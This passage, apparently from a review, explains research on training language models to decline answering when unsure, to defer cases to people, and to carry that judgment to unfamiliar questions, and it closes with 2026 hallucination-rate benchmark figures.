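He and colleagues wanted a single model that would follow whatever threshold the user put in the prompt. An earlier method had tried to train this with the penalty from the formula, but the model declined equally often at every threshold. He and colleagues attribute this to a standard training step that subtracts the average reward for a group of responses from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right six times. A wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%. After the division, right answers count 0.58 and wrong ones −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that include right answers, wrong answers and declined questions, and those were rare.

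Their own method, RLEC, leaves out the division, but the huge penalties at high thresholds can then overwhelm everything else the model is learning. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards at a threshold p by (1 − p)ᵇ and gradually raise b from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the largest penalties without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

They trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. Across eight benchmarks, the smaller model declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% requested. On a set of competition mathematics problems, raising a low threshold removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. When it had to answer everything, the smaller model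 was about as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way. But its overall score, which also counts right answers lost by declining, was lower than RLCR's (0.214 against 0.235), which suggests it declined some questions it should have answered.

### Training the judgment itself

Rewarding a model for declining may teach it when to output "I don't know" without making it better at recognizing a bad answer. Li and colleagues tried to train that ability directly. They collected pairs of attempts at the same mathematics problem and had a much larger model judge eight times which attempt was more trustworthy. They kept a pair only if at least five judgments agreed, then fine-tuned models on about 70,000 of these comparisons. They then gave the models ordinary mathematics training, which rewarded right answers and correct formatting but not declining.

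The 14-billion-parameter model then declined only 52% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 45% for a model trained without the comparisons. About 92% of the questions it declined were unanswerable. It was also slightly better at mathematics than the other model. Li and colleagues also found that rewarding right answers in mathematics made conventionally trained models less willing to decline. The largest drop, 17 percentage points, was in the smallest model. Training on comparisons made these drops smaller.

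In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correctly saying whether it knew an answer. Using their method, ESMA, they asked the model each trivia question in one conversation and whether it knew the answer in another.

| | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 points | 1 point |
| Answers wrongly | 0 points | 1 point |

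Correct answers earn points because, if only agreement counted, a model could earn full marks by answering everything wrongly and claiming to know nothing. ESMA creates many copies of the model with small random changes, scores each copy, and shifts the original towards the changes that scored best.

Park and colleagues measured the result with d′, the statistic from the study of Swiss doctors, where 0 means a model's claims about what it knows are unrelated to its accuracy. For a 3-billion-parameter model, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. When the model claimed to know an answer, it was wrong 30% of the time, down from 54%. It could still answer 31% of the questions it claimed not to know, barely down from 33%.

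Commercial models had a similar d′ in the same test (0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Claude was wrong on only 4% of the questions it claimed to know, but it correctly answered 82% of those it claimed not to know. An assistant that declined to answer whenever it claimed not to know would withhold many right answers.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, teach a model new facts while also training it to judge its own knowledge. They sort questions by whether the model has mastered the answer, is confused about it or lacks it, then use retrieved texts to write training examples for each group. A further training stage concentrates the model's probabilities when it answers correctly and spreads them out when it answers wrongly. Chen and colleagues report gains over other methods, but their main measure is accuracy, which gives no credit for declining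 to answer.

### Passing a case to a person

None of these methods takes account of who will answer the questions that the model declines. In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to keep and which to pass to a particular person. It should pass on a case when

h − k > m

Here m is the system's chance of being right, h is the person's chance on the same case, and k is the penalty for using the person's time, in the same units. A system that only abstains needs to estimate m, but one that defers must also estimate h, because a case that is hard for the system may be even harder for the person.

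A hypothetical program reads X-rays and can refer them to a doctor, with a penalty equal to 5 percentage points of accuracy. One version refers every case where it is less than 75% sure, and another decides which to refer by comparing itself with the doctor.

| Type of case | Program right | Doctor right | Fixed 75% threshold | Comparison with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fracture | 96% | 95% | Keep | Keep |
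| Injury near a child's growth plate | 80% | 98% | Keep | Pass on |
| Faint fracture | 60% | 85% | Pass on | Pass on |
| Rare bone tumour | 55% | 40% | Pass on | Keep |

With equal numbers of each type of case, 75% of the readings are right under the fixed threshold and about 84% under the comparison, although both versions hand off half the cases. Keeping the tumour case is better only if this doctor is the only alternative. A hospital with a bone specialist should send the case to that specialist, which requires estimating the specialist's accuracy too.

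To learn h, the program needs records of the doctor's own decisions on many cases, along with the correct diagnoses. Ordinary hospital records may mislead it. If she has treated only cases that other doctors sent her, the records show little about how she would do on the rest. If she saw the program's suggestion before she decided, the records don't show how well she reads an X-ray alone. Her accuracy may also fall if the program sends her only difficult cases. Because the program learns from one doctor's decisions, it may make poor choices for her replacement, even if the patients stay the same.

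The doctor's stated confidence is a weak substitute for such records. The American internists were nearly as confident about cases they usually got wrong as about ones they often got right, so a program that relied on their confidence would send them cases they could not diagnose.

### Beyond the training data

Warnings matter most on unfamiliar cases, for experts and trained models alike. The most important test of these methods is therefore distribution shift, a change that makes new cases differ from those in training. He and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and multi-step factual questions, but tested them more widely. These are the results for their larger model, with 30 billion parameters. The shortfall is how far the accuracy of its answers fell below the requested level, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. A model that always declined to answer would have an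 overall score of 0.

| Benchmark | Right when it had to answer | Average shortfall | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (factual questions like those in training) | 67% | 0.9 points | 0.258 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 79% | 0.3 points | 0.353 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27% | 0 points | 0.091 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 77% | 0.2 points | 0.336 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47% | 7.2 points | 0.112 |
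| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 20% | 20.9 points | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8% | 36.8 points | −0.132 |

The training carried over well to academic subjects and fairly well to graduate-level science, but it failed on obscure facts. The shortfall on SimpleQA Verified implies that only about 9% of the answers the model chose to give were right, compared with 8% when it had to answer everything. It declined far more questions than an ordinarily trained model, but it seems to have picked them almost at random, like the engineer whose confidence was unrelated to being right. RLCR had almost the same shortfall.

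Difficulty alone does not explain the failure, because the competition problems were also hard and the model met its targets on them. He and colleagues suggest that errors on obscure facts more often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder to separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't. In mathematics, a model can also detect a step that does not work or two attempts that disagree, but when it produces a false date, there may be no working to check.

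Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging about facts. They trained a small model on half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, so that it learned some answers but not others of the same kind. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had not been trained to judge its knowledge of them. This comes close to testing whether a model detects a missing fact or just recognizes a hard type of question. But the signal was weak. With a d′ of 0.65, a model that claimed to know 30% of the answers it lacked would claim to know only about 55% of those it had.

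ESMA also worked when the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know", a format not used in training. The 3-billion-parameter model's choice to answer or decline matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. Park and colleagues caution that recalling facts is a simple task and that judging one's own reasoning will require different skills.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained to compare mathematical reasoning could handle conflicting sources, using 458 questions with retrieved passages. They conclude that the ability transfers beyond mathematics, and their 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better overall than any other they tested. When the passages agreed, it gave the right answer 80% of the time, up from 68% before any of the training. But when the passages conflicted and the model should have declined to answer, it did so only 35% of the time, down from 42%,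 perhaps because the untrained model declined too often in general.

Small changes in the prompt's wording can also undo the training. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow particular thresholds, but it followed new ones inconsistently, and adding one line to the prompt stopped it from abstaining. Li and colleagues found that models rewarded for abstaining abstained much more reliably when the prompt invited them to. A developer who tested only with such prompts would overestimate how often the model abstains in ordinary use.

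Having a separate program decide when to abstain does not solve the problem either. Moon had a program apply a threshold to a model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, after adjusting these estimates to match the model's accuracy on one set of trivia questions. The program always declined more as the threshold rose, as it should. But the adjustment did not fit a second set, which included questions about little-known subjects, and there the program did worse at a threshold of 75% than inviting the model to reply "I abstain".

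### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Published figures for commercial models depend heavily on what each benchmark counts. AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions from many fields, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so answering pays above 50% confidence. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The website Live in the Future lists these rates for three models of 2026:

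| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

These figures are second-hand and easy to misread. The website also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, and the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions it did not get right. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%, or roughly 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website instead divides 86 by 57 and reports about 1.5, which is impossible because 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%. On those figures, GPT-5.5 would score 20 out of 100 under the benchmark's rule, but −54 if the rule deducted 3 points for each wrong answer.

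A separate benchmark by Fan and colleagues counts claims that the evidence does not support. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives average rates of 71.8% for GPT-5, 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 60% for Claude Opus. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering tended to do better. But a model can lower this rate by knowing more or by leaving out claims it cannot support, and the rate alone does not show which it did.
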